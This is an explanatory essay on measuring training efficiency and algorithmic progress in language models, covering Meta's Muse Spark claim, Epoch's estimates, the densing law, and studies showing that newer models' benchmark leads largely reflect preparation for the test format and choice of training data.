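The most prominent recent example is Meta's claim, made on 8 April 2026, that Muse Spark's training recipe is more than ten times as compute-efficient as Llama 4 Maverick's. Meta had spent nine months rebuilding its pretraining methods. It credits the gain to architecture, optimisation and data curation, but doesn't say how much each contributed. It also calls the new model significantly more efficient than the leading base models available for comparison.

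The post describes the fit to small models in a single sentence, without giving the performance measure, the slope of the line or the training data. *Life After Llama*, a news article on the release, reports that the parameter count and architecture were also undisclosed. Meta disclosed a little more in October, when it released the weights of an open version. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026), that model has 816 billion parameters and activates 42 billion of them, so each trillion training tokens would take about 2.5 × 10²³ operations.

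The claim is hard to interpret without the slope. At the Llama 2 slope of 0.238, a tenfold multiplier means 42% lower error at equal compute, for example 23% instead of 40%. If Meta measured loss and its slope was near 0.05, the same multiplier means only 11% lower loss. Both could be real improvements, but a reader would probably not guess that "over an order of magnitude" might describe either one.

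The case for reading the gap as training efficiency is strongest inside Meta, which has much better information than its readers. Its engineers know what went into both datasets, can give every model the same test and can train as many small models as they need. They also have a practical use for measuring the gap. Fortune (2026) reported that Meta plans a "scaling ladder" on which each generation of models validates the last before the company trains a bigger one. For this purpose, it doesn't matter whether the compute saving comes from data or architecture, provided that it persists at larger scale and the test reflects what Meta wants from the model.

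Outside Meta, the figure is mostly useful for rough comparisons. Magic puts Muse Spark's efficiency gain over Kimi K2 at 3.3 times. If that gain and Meta's tenfold gain over Maverick were measured in similar ways, Kimi K2's recipe would be at least three times as efficient as Maverick's, but nothing public confirms that they were.

### A number for forecasters

People who forecast AI progress combine better methods and larger budgets into one quantity called effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the training recipe relative to some earlier date. In a LessWrong post on rates of software and hardware progress, Eli Lifland guesses that efficiency improves about 6.3-fold a year while the compute used grows 4.5-fold. Effective compute would then grow 28-fold a year, with software accounting for 55% of the growth on a logarithmic scale. According to Epoch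 AI's review, such figures affect estimates of when AI will reach a given ability, how soon rivals can reproduce it on smaller budgets, and whether automating AI research would make progress accelerate.

The gap between one model and one family is too narrow a measurement to base a forecast on. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, therefore estimated an average rate of progress for the whole field. They collected over 400 models evaluated on Wikipedia articles and on Penn Treebank, a text collection long used to test language models. They had the loss, publication date, parameter count and amount of training text for about 231 of these models, published between 2012 and 2023. The main analysis includes at most three models from any one paper.

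They started from Hoffmann's formula for loss and let parameters and data become more valuable over time. With t as the number of years since a reference date, the effective quantities are

N_eff = N × e^(r × t) and D_eff = D × e^(s × t),

and these replace N and D in the formula. Because training compute is about 6 × N × D, effective compute is

C_eff = C × e^((r + s) × t),

which doubles every ln 2 / (r + s) years. This resembles a reference line that moves steadily downward with the calendar, with all developers on the same line at any given date.

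Ho and colleagues compared about 90 variants of the model by leaving out one observation at a time and predicting it from the rest. The preferred variant omits the floor E, which their data could not estimate precisely. It gives a doubling time of 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.5 to 14.3 months. This means the compute needed for a given loss fell by a factor of about 2.7 a year, with a plausible range of 1.8 to 6.3. Pooling the ten best variants gives a similar doubling time of 7.8 months but a wider interval, from 1.5 to 17.6 months.

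Extending the trend from 2014 to 2023 implies a total efficiency gain of about 22,000 times, while physical compute grew roughly a million-fold. Ho and colleagues advise caution about the first figure because they never observed a gain of even 10,000 times in their data. They also acknowledge that their model cannot separate the effect of better data from that of better use of the same data. The estimate therefore fits the broad definition of a recipe, but it is less suitable for measuring how fast algorithms improve.

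The estimate has since become much less certain. *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) disputes the assumption that all developers have equally good methods at any given time. Developers see how well their methods work in small experiments and then decide how far to scale them. If those with weaker methods compensate by using more text, large datasets will be associated with mediocre results in the sample, and the fitted exponent for data will be too small. The rate of progress is calculated by dividing by that exponent, so the estimate will be too high. If the developers with the best methods also use the most text, the estimate will be too low.

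Ho and colleagues' exponent for data is about 0.04, while experiments that keep the algorithm fixed give about 0.37. Taken at face value, the difference means the estimated rate of progress is nine times too high, and correcting it would stretch the 8.4 months to more than six years. Whitfill calls this a first-pass argument, because the exponents could differ for other reasons, and Ho and colleagues had attributed the difference to the scale of their models. He also ran simulations with a true rate of 45% a year. A correlation of −0.5 between dataset size and unobserved quality raised the estimate to 93%, and a correlation of +0.5 lowered it to 16.5%. The sizes of these errors depend on his assumptions, as he says, but this kind of bias applies to almost any estimate from published models.

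In his 2026 review, Ho called the criticism "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal". He lists the 2024 estimate with the same central value, about 3 times a year, and a new 95% interval of 1.5 to 64, calculated from updated data. Several newer estimates in the same list are higher, but they rely on benchmark scores and partly include later stages of training. Ho's best guess is about 10 times a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50.

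One of his supporting cases is a standard compute-scaling comparison. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as GPT-3 but does substantially better on MMLU. Compared with the relation between compute and MMLU scores among OpenAI's non-reasoning models, the difference implies that training efficiency improved by a factor of 2 to 5 each year. Over the five years between the two models, that compounds to a factor of about 30 to 3,000, so the total gain is very uncertain even in this favourable example.

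Comparisons that depend on a few record-setting models can give absurd results. GPT-5 appeared about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed similarly with a fifth of the compute. A fivefold gain every month would compound to 5¹², or about 244 million times, in a year. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* takes a more careful approach. For each level of a general capability index, it fits a trend to the models that reached that level with the least compute so far, then averages the trends using subjective weights. Its 60-fold rate describes how quickly others can reproduce an existing ability. Imitation may be much easier than discovery, particularly when a newer model can learn from an older one's output, and the usual count of training compute excludes the compute used to produce that output.

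Ho finds the high figures hard to reconcile with the changes in model design. A tenfold gain each year would imply a millionfold gain over the nearly six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, yet their architectures are fairly similar. He attributes much of the gain to data, and some to changes whose benefit grows with compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) supports the explanation based on compute. At 2023 compute levels, the switch from the LSTM, an older type of network, to the transformer accounts for 72% of the measured gain on a logarithmic scale.

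### The densing law

*Densing Law of LLMs* (Xiao, Cai and colleagues, 2024) turned Mistral's idea of equivalent sizes into a general measure. It defines a model's capability density as its effective size divided by its actual size. The effective size is the number of parameters a reference family would need to get the same score. A density of 2 means the reference family would need twice as many parameters as the model has.

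The calculation uses loss as an intermediate step because the reference models are too small to score above chance on most of the tests. The team trained models of six sizes, from 5 million to 800 million parameters, on the data used for MiniCPM-3-4B. They fitted a formula that predicts a model's loss on a worked answer, given the question, from its number of parameters and training tokens. They then used larger MiniCPM-3 models to fit an S-shaped curve from that loss to the benchmark score. To find another model's effective size, they use the curve to convert its score to a loss, then solve the formula for the number of parameters that would give that loss, assuming 1 trillion training tokens.

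Xiao and colleagues applied this to 29 open base models, using MMLU and four tests of reasoning, mathematics and programming. Llama 1, from February 2023, has a density below 0.1, and the best models of 2024 reach about 3. A straight line fitted to the logarithm of the highest density so far gives a doubling time of 95 days, or growth of about 14 times a year. The line has an R² of 0.91, meaning that time accounts for 91% of the variation, but they report no confidence interval. The R² is less impressive than it looks, because a series of record highs can only go up.

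The updated version appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in November 2025. The Tsinghua University article *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law"* reports that it covers 51 models released up to April 2025 and finds a doubling time of 3.5 months, or about 11-fold growth a year. This rate is slightly slower than before, but the revision is small compared with the change in Epoch's interval.

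Density measures how good a model is for its size, and a developer can raise it just by training the model for longer. Xiao and colleagues attribute the increase largely to more and better data, and note that Llama 1 was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens and Llama 3 on 15 trillion. Training on those extra tokens took more compute. MiniCPM-3-4B has a density of about 3 even though the reference models use its own training data, most likely because it was trained on far more than the 1 trillion tokens assumed for them. The law therefore probably overstates progress in training efficiency considerably. It is better suited to a company that wants to run a model on a phone, the kind of model that the team and its partner ModelBest develop.

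For buyers who use a model through a paid service, *The Price of Progress* (2025) measures the saving more directly. It finds that the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. Restricting the data to open models, to reduce the effect of changing profit margins, and dividing out the fall in hardware prices leaves a factor of about 3 a year, which it attributes to better algorithms. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) compares this estimate with Epoch's original one and with a guess of about 4 times a year from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. The three numbers are close, but they only weakly confirm each other because one concerns the cost of running models and another the compute needed to train them.

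Xiao and colleagues also warn that some models are over-optimised for popular benchmarks, and planned to use newly written tests. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) describes a test that is much harder to prepare for. It has 1,400 questions on obscure facts that a model cannot work out from anything else it knows, such as the exact year an organisation was founded. Across 89 open models, the score rises with the logarithm of the parameter count, and newer models do no better than older ones of the same size. Mistral 7B also had its smallest advantage over Llama 2 in factual recall, and phi-3-mini had no advantage there.

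## The case that the gap reflects preparation for the test

In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) argue that newer models beat older ones at equal compute mainly because the newer models' training data resemble the tests. To check this, they trained 56 models further on the same task-relevant data and then tested them again.

### Preparation without leaked questions

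Training on the test task means using knowledge of the kind of question in a benchmark during training. It differs from contamination, in which the test questions themselves appear in the training text. The developers of Qwen, OLMo 1.7 and MAP-Neo put instruction data into pretraining. Stability AI rewrote some of StableLM 2's pretraining text to look more like question answering. Google and Meta chose the data mixes for Gemma and Llama 3 partly by how candidate mixes affected benchmark scores, which favours text that resembles the benchmarks, even if unintentionally. By 2025 researchers were openly pursuing this kind of matching, as in *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025). A base model may therefore have had substantial training on the test task before any instruction tuning.

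Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues don't regard this as cheating. They compare it to the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, 2,340 metres above sea level, where runners who had trained at altitude were better prepared. The organisers did not ban altitude training, and other athletes took it up. For benchmarks, they similarly propose giving every model the same preparation before the test, since nobody can reliably detect or forbid the practice.

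### Newer and older models at equal compute

The 56 base models range from 70 million parameters (Pythia) to 70 billion (Llama 2). All have a known number of training tokens, so their training compute can be estimated in the usual way, and no technical report mentions fine-tuning them. The researchers split the models at November 2023 because technical reports began to describe the practices above around then. Twenty models date from after that month, and the largest of them has 20 billion parameters.

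They fitted the formula

A = α × max(0, log C − c_e) + θN + r + ε

to the models' scores. A is accuracy, C is pretraining compute, and r is the accuracy that guessing would give. The constant c_e is the logarithm of the compute at which models start to beat chance. Below that point the max term is zero, and above it accuracy rises by α for each unit of log C. (This α is a slope in accuracy, not the slope of the reference line.) N is not the number of parameters here. It equals 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for the others, so θ is the newer models' average lead once compute is taken into account. The last term, ε, is random noise.

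The formula gives the newer models the same lead at every level of compute. To test whether the lead was statistically significant, the researchers treated each family as one group, since models trained on the same data are not independent evidence.

Newer models led by 7.3 points on MMLU and 19.1 on GSM8K, and both leads were significant. In the middle of the Llama 2 range, where the reference line gives an MMLU error of 41.2%, a 7.3-point lead would mean a compute multiplier of about 2.3.

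The researchers then fine-tuned all 56 models on the same material. For MMLU they used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions, or 30 million tokens, from the training sets of other benchmarks. For GSM8K they used about 600,000 examples of mathematical reasoning, or 200 million tokens. They trained each model on this material three times. Afterwards, newer and older models differed by about half a point on each benchmark, which was not significant. On MMLU, the newer models scored slightly lower.

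Many older models that had been scoring around chance gained more than ten points, while the newer models gained comparatively little. This is what one would expect if the newer models had already been prepared for the test.

### Recreating the gap in older models

If preparation explains the newer models' lead, preparing copies of older models should give the copies a similar lead over the originals. The researchers took the models from before November 2023 that were trained with at least 7 × 10²¹ operations, the amount used for the smallest newer model, and fine-tuned a copy of each with one pass through the same material. The copies led the originals by 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K. These leads are slightly larger than those of the newer models, perhaps because not every newer model had been prepared. When the researchers fine-tuned both groups further, the difference fell to 0.6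 points on each benchmark.

This experiment is hard to reconcile with the view that the gap reflects more efficient training. One pass through 30 million tokens adds 0.0015% to the training compute of a Llama 2 model, which was trained on 2 trillion tokens. According to the reference line, Llama 2 would need more than twice the compute to gain seven points in the middle of its range. Older models gained more than seven points on average with almost no extra compute. The compute multiplier is correct only if the developer of the older model changes nothing except scale.

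A further check tested whether a classifier could tell newer models from older ones using only their compute and accuracy. It was right 64.6% of the time with MMLU scores and 73.9% with GSM8K scores, compared with 50% for guessing. After the older models were trained on 64,000 practice examples, its success rate fell to about 52% on both benchmarks. But the classifier had so few newer models to learn from that it could easily have missed a modest difference.

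### The same questions in another format

The clearest evidence comes from changing the format of the test questions. An MMLU prompt lists four lettered options, and the model has to pick one. In cloze evaluation, the prompt contains only the question. The researcher calculates the probability the model assigns to the text of each possible answer and counts the most probable answer as the model's choice.

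ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, and HellaSwag, a test of common sense, normally use the cloze method. In that format, the newer models had no significant lead at equal compute. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues rewrote both tests in MMLU's format, the newer models led by 12.0 and 11.4 points. Fine-tuning every model on the MMLU practice material shrank the differences to 1.4 and 0.9 points, neither significant. That material was not made for ARC or HellaSwag, so the models seem to have needed practice with the type of task more than with similar questions.

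The reverse change, switching MMLU to cloze prompts, cut the gap between newer and older models from about 7 points to 0.8, which was no longer significant. The models and questions were the same, and only the way a model gave its answer had changed. Newer models were better at choosing a letter, but there was little sign that they knew more. The result also makes leaked questions an unlikely explanation, because a model that had memorised the answers should have an advantage in the cloze version too.

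*LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) tracked how one model acquired facts during training, and its results support the idea that choosing among options is a separate skill from recalling a fact. The model became competent at completing a sentence with the right fact after 70,000 training steps, at multiple-choice questions after 99,000, and at a negated version of those questions after 868,000. A benchmark line based on multiple-choice scores from that period would have mixed the two skills.

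Format could have a large effect for models such as phi-3. Nathan Lambert compared phi-3's textbook-like training data to MMLU in content and format. But the phi models are not among the 56 models in the study, so its results can't show how much of phi-3-mini's elevenfold multiplier would remain after equal preparation. That multiplier is also much larger than the average lead in the study.

### Whole families and the compute frontier

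The adjustment also changes comparisons between families. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues chose three families whose training probably included very different amounts of test preparation. Pythia's training text is a collection of curated datasets that probably contains little test-like material. Llama 2 was trained mostly on web pages, which are likely to contain more, and Qwen 1.5's pretraining mix included instruction data.

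Before fine-tuning, Qwen 1.5 consistently outperformed the other two model families, while every Pythia model scored no better than chance. A reader would have concluded that Qwen's recipe was much more efficient and that making Pythia larger achieved nothing. After fine-tuning, the three families followed very similar trends, and none was clearly superior. Across all 56 models, fine-tuning changed a model's MMLU rank by 4.8 places on average and 16 at most.

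The researchers also measured progress in the field by drawing Pareto frontiers, which trace the best accuracy available for each amount of compute. They drew one for models from before November 2023 and another for all models, then measured the area between them. Fine-tuning all the models equally reduced this area from 0.18 to 0.03 on MMLU and from 0.42 to 0.08 on GSM8K. Most of the apparent improvement in accuracy at a given amount of compute therefore disappeared.

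Some of the newer models had the different advantage of needing much less compute to run. Llama 3 8B closely matches Llama 2 70B with about a ninth of the parameters, and the two took a similar amount of compute to train. Under Hoffmann and colleagues' scaling laws, a model so heavily over-trained should perform worse than one that used the same compute optimally. So matching the older model at equal compute is an achievement, even though the compute multiplier would be about 1.

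Practice on the task also makes a reference line easier to fit. For models from before November 2023, the compute at which MMLU scores rise above chance fell from 1.3 × 10²² operations to 5.6 × 10²⁰ after practice on 64,000 examples. A straight line in the logarithm of compute then explained 95% of the variation in accuracy, up from 63%. On GSM8K, practice on 320,000 examples raised the share explained from 52% to 86%. The fit can then include small models that would otherwise be left out, but the line describes models prepared for one task.

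### Benchmarks where some of the lead survived

The result holds up well when the models are grouped or selected differently. Splitting them at September 2023 or January 2024 instead leaves differences of at most 1.4 points after fine-tuning. The researchers also compared models trained mainly on English with those trained on English and Chinese, regardless of date. The bilingual models led by 9.2 points on MMLU and 12.5 on GSM8K before fine-tuning, and by about one point afterward. Among 36 instruction-tuned and chat models, fine-tuning cut the newer models' lead from 6.3 to 0.1 points on MMLU and from 15.4 to 2.7 on GSM8K.

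Results were more mixed on five harder benchmarks: MMLU Pro, which has ten answer options per question; GPQA, which has graduate-level science questions; the reasoning tests MuSR and BBH; and the hardest level of the MATH competition problems. The researchers reused their fine-tuned models without preparing them specifically for these tests.

| Benchmark | Newer models' lead, in points | Difference after equal fine-tuning | Still significant? |
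|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 7.3 | 0.5 | No |
| GSM8K | 19.1 | 0.5 | No |
| GPQA | 1.4 | 0.2 | No |
| MuSR | 1.5 | 0.0 | No |
| BBH | 2.5 | 1.5 | No |
| MMLU Pro | 3.6 | 2.4 | Yes |
| MATH Level 5 | 1.6 | 1.3 | Yes |

After fine-tuning, two thirds of the lead remained on MMLU Pro and about four fifths on MATH Level 5. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suspect that the practice material was not close enough to these tests. Most of its multiple-choice questions had four options, so the models had little practice choosing E, F or G. When they cut MMLU Pro's questions to four options, fine-tuning reduced the lead from 4.9 points to 1.6, which was no longer significant.

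That supports their explanation for MMLU Pro. They offered a similar explanation for MATH, whose problems contain much more equation formatting than the practice material, but did not test it. The remaining lead on MATH could equally well reflect better mathematical ability.

### What equal fine-tuning might erase

Fine-tuning can bring two models to the same score either by simply giving one of them practice it lacked or by teaching it something the other had already learned. The adjustment alone cannot distinguish these explanations. Attributing the lost lead to preparation therefore requires several assumptions, which the researchers set out as a causal model.

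In this model, the date of training affects a model's compute and its preparation, and all three affect its accuracy. Outsiders can't observe the preparation, but fine-tuning is supposed to bring every model to the same level. The remaining difference then gives the direct effect of date, ψ:

accuracy after fine-tuning = f(C) + ψN + constant.

The change in accuracy gives the effect that runs through preparation, φ:

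accuracy before − accuracy after = g(C) + φN + constant.

Here f and g are functions of compute, and N again marks the newer models. The estimates of φ are 7.1 points for MMLU and 16.8 for GSM8K. The estimates of ψ are −0.4 and 0.0, so they show no improvement from anything other than compute and preparation.

The GSM8K estimate has a standard error of 3.2 points, so a real lead of about 6 points, roughly a third of the original lead, would still be compatible with the data. The MMLU estimate is more precise, with a standard error of 0.9 points.

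Two of the assumptions are explicit. The first is that fine-tuning a finished model has much the same effect as mixing similar material into pretraining, and the second is that there is enough fine-tuning that earlier practice no longer makes a difference. The experiment with older models supports the first, and the fact that they caught up supports the second.

The calculation also assumes that fine-tuning only prepares models for the test. This is plausible for MMLU, where changing the format removed the gap without teaching the models anything. It is more doubtful for GSM8K, because fine-tuning on hundreds of thousands of mathematical examples probably teaches some mathematics. A newer model that learned the same mathematics in pretraining was already better at mathematics before the fine-tuning, but the calculation counts its lead as preparation. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues define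 training on the test task broadly enough to cover this case. The argument that newer models have no greater ability is therefore stronger for MMLU than for GSM8K.

Fine-tuning could also have damaged the newer models. At the standard learning rate, which sets how far each training step changes the parameters, accuracy fell for five of them: Qwen 2, Gemma 7B, Llama 3 8B and two OLMo models. The researchers used a lower rate for these five. They then ran a check on MMLU that deliberately favoured the newer models, choosing the best of five rates for each one. This moved the newer models from half a point behind to half a point ahead. Poor settings therefore don't explain the result on MMLU, but the researchers did not run this check on GSM8K.

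After fine-tuning, the differences between old and new recipes disappeared, but the effect of compute remained. Large models still beat small ones, and the regression explained 99% of the variation in MMLU accuracy, up from 94% before fine-tuning.

A follow-up addresses the worry that rankings after fine-tuning are an artefact of the fine-tuning. In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) tested 61 models on 24 benchmarks, fine-tuning each model on a benchmark's training set before testing it. They measured agreement between rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings put every pair of models in the same order and −1 when they put every pair in opposite orders. With fine-tuning, the average τ between benchmarks rose from 0.52 to 0.76, so two benchmarks agreed on the order of about 88% of model pairs on average, instead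 of 76%.

For base models, they also compared these rankings with pretraining loss on Wikipedia, StackExchange and scientific papers from 2025, which none of the models could have seen. Loss measured before any fine-tuning predicted the ranking after it, with an average τ of 0.78. Fine-tuning therefore seems to reveal a difference that already existed. But the models range from 70 million to 14 billion parameters, so almost any sensible measure would put most of them in the right order. The high agreement doesn't show that the method preserves a small but real difference between two recipes at the same compute. The choice of benchmarks also favours the method a little, because the researchers dropped six on which fine-tuning behaved oddly, for instance by failing to improve more than a fifth of the models.

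Preparation can also be useful to people who use a model as released, since they benefit from its ability to follow a question format or set out a calculation, however it gained that ability. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt accept this and distinguish a model's performance on release from its potential after adaptation. They compare ordinary leaderboards to exams that reward the weaker student who crammed, and their own leaderboard, LM-Harmony, ranks models by potential. A company that plans to fine-tune a base model should care more about potential. So should anyone who uses the gap to estimate training efficiency, since the missing practice takes so little compute.

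Chen, Zhang and Hardt (2026), in *Leaderboard Incentives*, argue that equal tuning would also discourage developers from preparing for tests. In their mathematical model, each developer weighs the reward for a higher rank against the effort of more practice. If overtaking the next model takes little enough effort, the competition has no stable outcome. Practice has diminishing returns, so overtaking takes much more effort when every model is trained before the test. They estimated the effect from curves fitted to five Qwen2.5 models on a test of common sense. Without prior tuning, 18 extra training steps were enough to change the ranking, but after 3,000 steps of equal tuning it would take at least 384,668.

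The second number is an extreme extrapolation, since the experiment ran for only 3,000 steps. The proof that rankings follow ability also assumes that an abler model always scores higher given equal practice. Chen, Zhang and Hardt checked this assumption within one model family, using size as a stand-in for ability. They concede that tuning may make it harder to distinguish how well a model generalises from how well it adapts.

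### Reasoning models and later releases

More recent work has applied the adjustment to reasoning models, which developers train further on problems with checkable answers. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, compared Qwen2.5-Math base models with versions that various teams had fine-tuned for reasoning. Their method first uses reinforcement learning on only one labelled example to teach the model the task's format. It then trains the model on the benchmark's questions without the correct answers, rewarding it for giving the most common answer among its own attempts.

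In the original papers' scores, the fine-tuned versions of the 7B model beat the base model by an average of 27 points. The gap almost vanished after Wang and Heckel gave every model the same practice. A direct test can be badly misleading, as it was for a small Llama model. The base version's published score on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, was 0.6%, but it scored 40.5% after practice. The fine-tuned version's lead fell from 49.4 points to 5.8.

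Practising on the test questions, even without their answers, might inflate the scores. To check, Wang and Heckel trained models on half of MATH500 and tested them on the other half, where they did almost as well.

One model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill, kept a consistent lead after equal practice. It had learned from the output of a much stronger model, and Wang and Heckel think this improved its reasoning, not just its familiarity with the task. This exception shows that the adjustment can preserve a real difference between models, even one that comes from training data. But the models share base models, so the experiment concerns differences that arise after pretraining and doesn't directly test a compute multiplier for pretraining.

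Wang and Heckel also found that scores after ordinary equal fine-tuning depend on the choice of training data. They trained one model separately on 1,000 examples from each of four reasoning datasets, and its accuracy on MATH500 varied by more than 16% depending on the dataset. Two laboratories could therefore fine-tune the same models on different data and get different gaps. With Wang and Heckel's own method, changing the one labelled example moved the score by less than 1%. Selen Erkan of the AI company Aleph Alpha describes a lighter alternative that freezes the model and trains only ten vectors placed before each question, for 80 steps. So little training should be less likely to teach the model anything new, though it might also leave some models underprepared.

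*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) uses about 7,000 models that had been through post-training (the stages after pretraining) to estimate the score that only the top 2% exceed at each level of pretraining compute. To see whether this boundary moves over time, the researchers fitted it to models from one period and tested it on models from the next, up to March 2025. The boundary hardly moved on GPQA, BBH, MuSR and MMLU Pro, where the share of new models above it stayed within two percentage points of the intended 2%, but it kept rising on MATH Level 5.

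If developers were getting steadily more ability from each unit of compute, the boundary should rise on every benchmark, so the four stable benchmarks fit the preparation argument better. But the later periods last only three months each. Even a tenfold efficiency gain per year, Anson Ho's best guess, would be only a 1.8-fold gain over three months, which this comparison might miss. Many entries are also variants of the same base models, so they provide limited evidence about new pretraining recipes.

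The rise in mathematics scores could reflect better training or more practice, and the boundary alone doesn't show which. Zhang, Jin and colleagues found that base models already score close to the boundary on MMLU Pro but far below it on MATH Level 5. Later training can therefore raise a base model's mathematics score a great deal, so a gap between two base models on that test is a poor guide to how they will compare after that training.

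## Experiments that change only the training data

Equal fine-tuning adjusts for differences in training data after the models have been trained. A more direct method is to train the same model several times with the same compute, changing only the training text. Published models rarely allow this comparison because, as *DataDecide* (2025) points out, they differ in data, optimiser and design at once. *DataDecide* therefore uses its own models, trained in 14 sizes on 25 corpora (collections of training text).

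### From compute to loss, then from loss to error

A reference line relates training compute directly to benchmark error. This relation can be split into two steps, from compute to pretraining loss and from loss to error, and the data mix affects both. The first step follows a power law with a floor. The second follows the formula, given earlier, that Gadre and colleagues used.

In the first step, the fitted constants depend on how closely the training text resembles the sample used to measure loss. In the second, they depend on how much the learning that lowers the loss also helps the model answer the benchmark questions. A model that gets better at predicting recipes and product reviews will have a lower loss on web pages, but it may have learned very little school science. Two models can therefore have the same loss but different benchmark errors.

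Gadre's team trained 104 models on three corpora. C4 and RefinedWeb are filtered web pages, while RedPajama adds other sources such as books and code. They measured every model's loss on C4 text and fitted the second step separately for each corpus. A single curve for all three would have been misleading, because a model trained on C4 predicts C4 text better without necessarily doing better on the tests.

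With separate curves, forecasts of a 6.9-billion-parameter model's average error were off by 0.05% of the true value for RedPajama, 0.14% for C4 and 2.9% for RefinedWeb. The RedPajama result was probably partly luck, because leaving one 1.4-billion-parameter model out of the fit raised the forecast's error to 10.6%. Forecasts for HellaSwag alone were off by 26% for RedPajama and about 80% for C4 and RefinedWeb.

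The two steps also split the compute multiplier into two factors. Suppose a new model used compute C₁. The reference family would reach the new model's loss at compute C_L and its benchmark error at C₂. Then

C₂/C₁ = (C_L/C₁) × (C₂/C_L).

The first factor is the compute saved in reaching a given loss. The second is the extra compute the reference family would need to match the new model's error, because its own error is higher at the same loss.

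For example, suppose a new model has the same compute and loss as a member of the reference family, but an error of 36% where the older model has 40%. The first factor is 1. With the Llama 2 slope of 0.238, the second is (40/36)^(1/0.238), or 1.56. A reader of the benchmark chart would conclude that the new recipe needs over a third less compute, even though the new model predicts text no better than the old one.

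### Retraining with one change at a time

To find out which choices affect the second step, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, trained models from scratch and changed one thing at a time. In place of benchmark error, they measured how badly a model predicts the correct answer when given the question. This task loss keeps falling even while a model's accuracy is stuck at chance. It follows the loss on general text along a curve of the form

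L_task = K × (L_text − E_text)^κ + E_task,

where E_text and E_task are the lowest losses attainable on each and K and κ are fitted constants.

The experiments started with a small Llama-type model trained on FineWeb-Edu, a web corpus filtered for educational value. They then tested whether the new models produced by each change fell on the same curve. A change that only makes training faster or slower moves a model along the curve, while one that alters the relation between the two losses produces a new curve. The analysis used more than 6,000 checkpoints, some from models that other teams had trained.

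Changing the training data moved the curve a long way. Switching from Llama to Mamba hardly moved it, even though Mamba has a very different design that carries a running summary of the text instead of comparing each token with earlier ones. The tokenizer generally had a minor effect, and model size, the length of text the model handles at once and the optimiser settings had almost none.

The table below compares six of the team's models, each after training on about 8 billion tokens. The Pile is a corpus of many kinds of text, from research papers to computer code. The team used a version without copyrighted material. The general-text loss is averaged over five corpora, and the task loss over five tests.

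| Design | Training text | Loss on general text | Loss on task answers | Loss on MMLU answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 417M | FineWeb-Edu | 3.58 | 4.04 | 2.24 |
| Mamba, 421M | FineWeb-Edu | 3.63 | 3.88 | 2.14 |
| Llama, 417M | C4 | 3.58 | 4.78 | 5.33 |
| Mamba, 421M | C4 | 3.61 | 4.75 | 5.04 |
| Llama, 417M | The Pile | 3.41 | 4.68 | 4.46 |
| Mamba, 421M | The Pile | 3.41 | 4.70 | 4.51 |

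The Llama models trained on FineWeb-Edu and C4 have the same loss on general text, but their task losses differ by 0.74. Changing a model's design while keeping its training data the same changes the task loss by at most 0.16. The two models trained on the Pile have the lowest loss on general text of the six, but they do clearly worse on the tasks than the models trained on FineWeb-Edu, so ranking the models by loss on general text would not put the best ones for these tasks first.

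MMLU alone accounts for about five sixths of that 0.74. On the other four tests, the average losses are 4.49 and 4.65. The C4 model actually does better on HellaSwag and on PIQA, a test about everyday physical tasks.

Format may explain most of the MMLU difference. MMLU normally asks for a letter, and a model that split its probability equally among the four answer letters would have a loss of ln 4, or 1.39. All six models have a higher loss than that. If the researchers scored letters, the models trained on FineWeb-Edu were mainly better at predicting that the answer would be one of the four letters, not at choosing the correct one. This would be the same format effect that Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found, but here it would come from an ordinary choice of web corpus, without any instruction data.

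These results help explain a model's distance from a reference line. If architecture has little effect on the second step, from loss to benchmark error, an architectural improvement should mostly lower the loss at the same compute. Better data can lower the loss, change the relation between loss and error, or both. A large gap in benchmark error without a matching gap in loss therefore suggests a difference in training data.

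A group of outside models did deviate from the curves, possibly because they used the same parameters to read tokens in and to predict them. Mayilvahanan and colleagues also cite other work in which increasing a model's depth during training changed how perplexity translated into accuracy. Chen and colleagues' 7.4-billion-parameter model gains depth in a similar way, so its 1.8-fold saving measured by loss may not match its saving on benchmarks. The models that Mayilvahanan's team trained in full were small, using at most about 2 × 10¹⁹ operations each. The analysis also includes a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, but one trained for only a few steps. The team thinks larger models are unlikely to behave differently.

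### A corpus without code or mathematics

Leaving a subject out of the training data can make the compute multiplier meaningless on tests of that subject. Krajewski and colleagues, whose accuracy formula appeared earlier, trained their main models on a mix of 75% web pages, 15% code and 10% worked mathematics. They then trained models with the same architecture on C4 alone, at 44 compute budgets from 10¹⁸ to 6 × 10²¹ operations.

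On eight of the twelve benchmarks, which tested general knowledge and language, the C4 models rose more than ten percentage points above chance, and their accuracy followed the same kind of curve as before. On code and mathematics, the models scored no better than chance at any budget.

A line fitted to the C4 models' results on GSM8K would be flat. The mixed-data family would have a finite compute multiplier over the C4 family in general question answering, but its multiplier in mathematics would be undefined, because the C4 family never reaches the mixed-data family's score. Both families use the same architecture and optimiser.

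A milder version of this extreme example could easily affect real comparisons. If the reference family was trained mostly on web pages, almost any newer model with mathematics in its pretraining data will look highly efficient on a mathematics benchmark. The power law can still fit both families well, because a good fit shows only that each family improves regularly on its own data.

### Seven years of recipes and corpora

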